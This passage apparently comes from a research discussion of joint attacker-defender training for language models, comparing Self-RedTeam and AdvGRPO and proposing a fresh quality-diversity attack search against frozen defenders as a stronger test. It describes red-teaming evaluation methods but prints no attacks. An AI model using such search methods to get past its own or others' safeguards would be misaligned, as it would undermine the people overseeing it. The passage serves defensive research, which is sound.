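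These results show that joint training can protect a model against some attacks that its training partner didn't generate. But attacks from a fixed list are easier to resist than those found by a new search, as Rainbow Teaming's results showed. Self-RedTeam's paper reports gains over training on fixed attacks, both on fixed benchmarks and in what it calls dynamic evaluations. AdvGRPO's paper reports results only on fixed lists.

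A stronger test would freeze each finished defender and run a new quality-diversity search against it, using the same budget for every model and a mutator not used in training. Repeating the search with more attempts would show whether the defender had become hard to break or only slowed the search for successful attacks.
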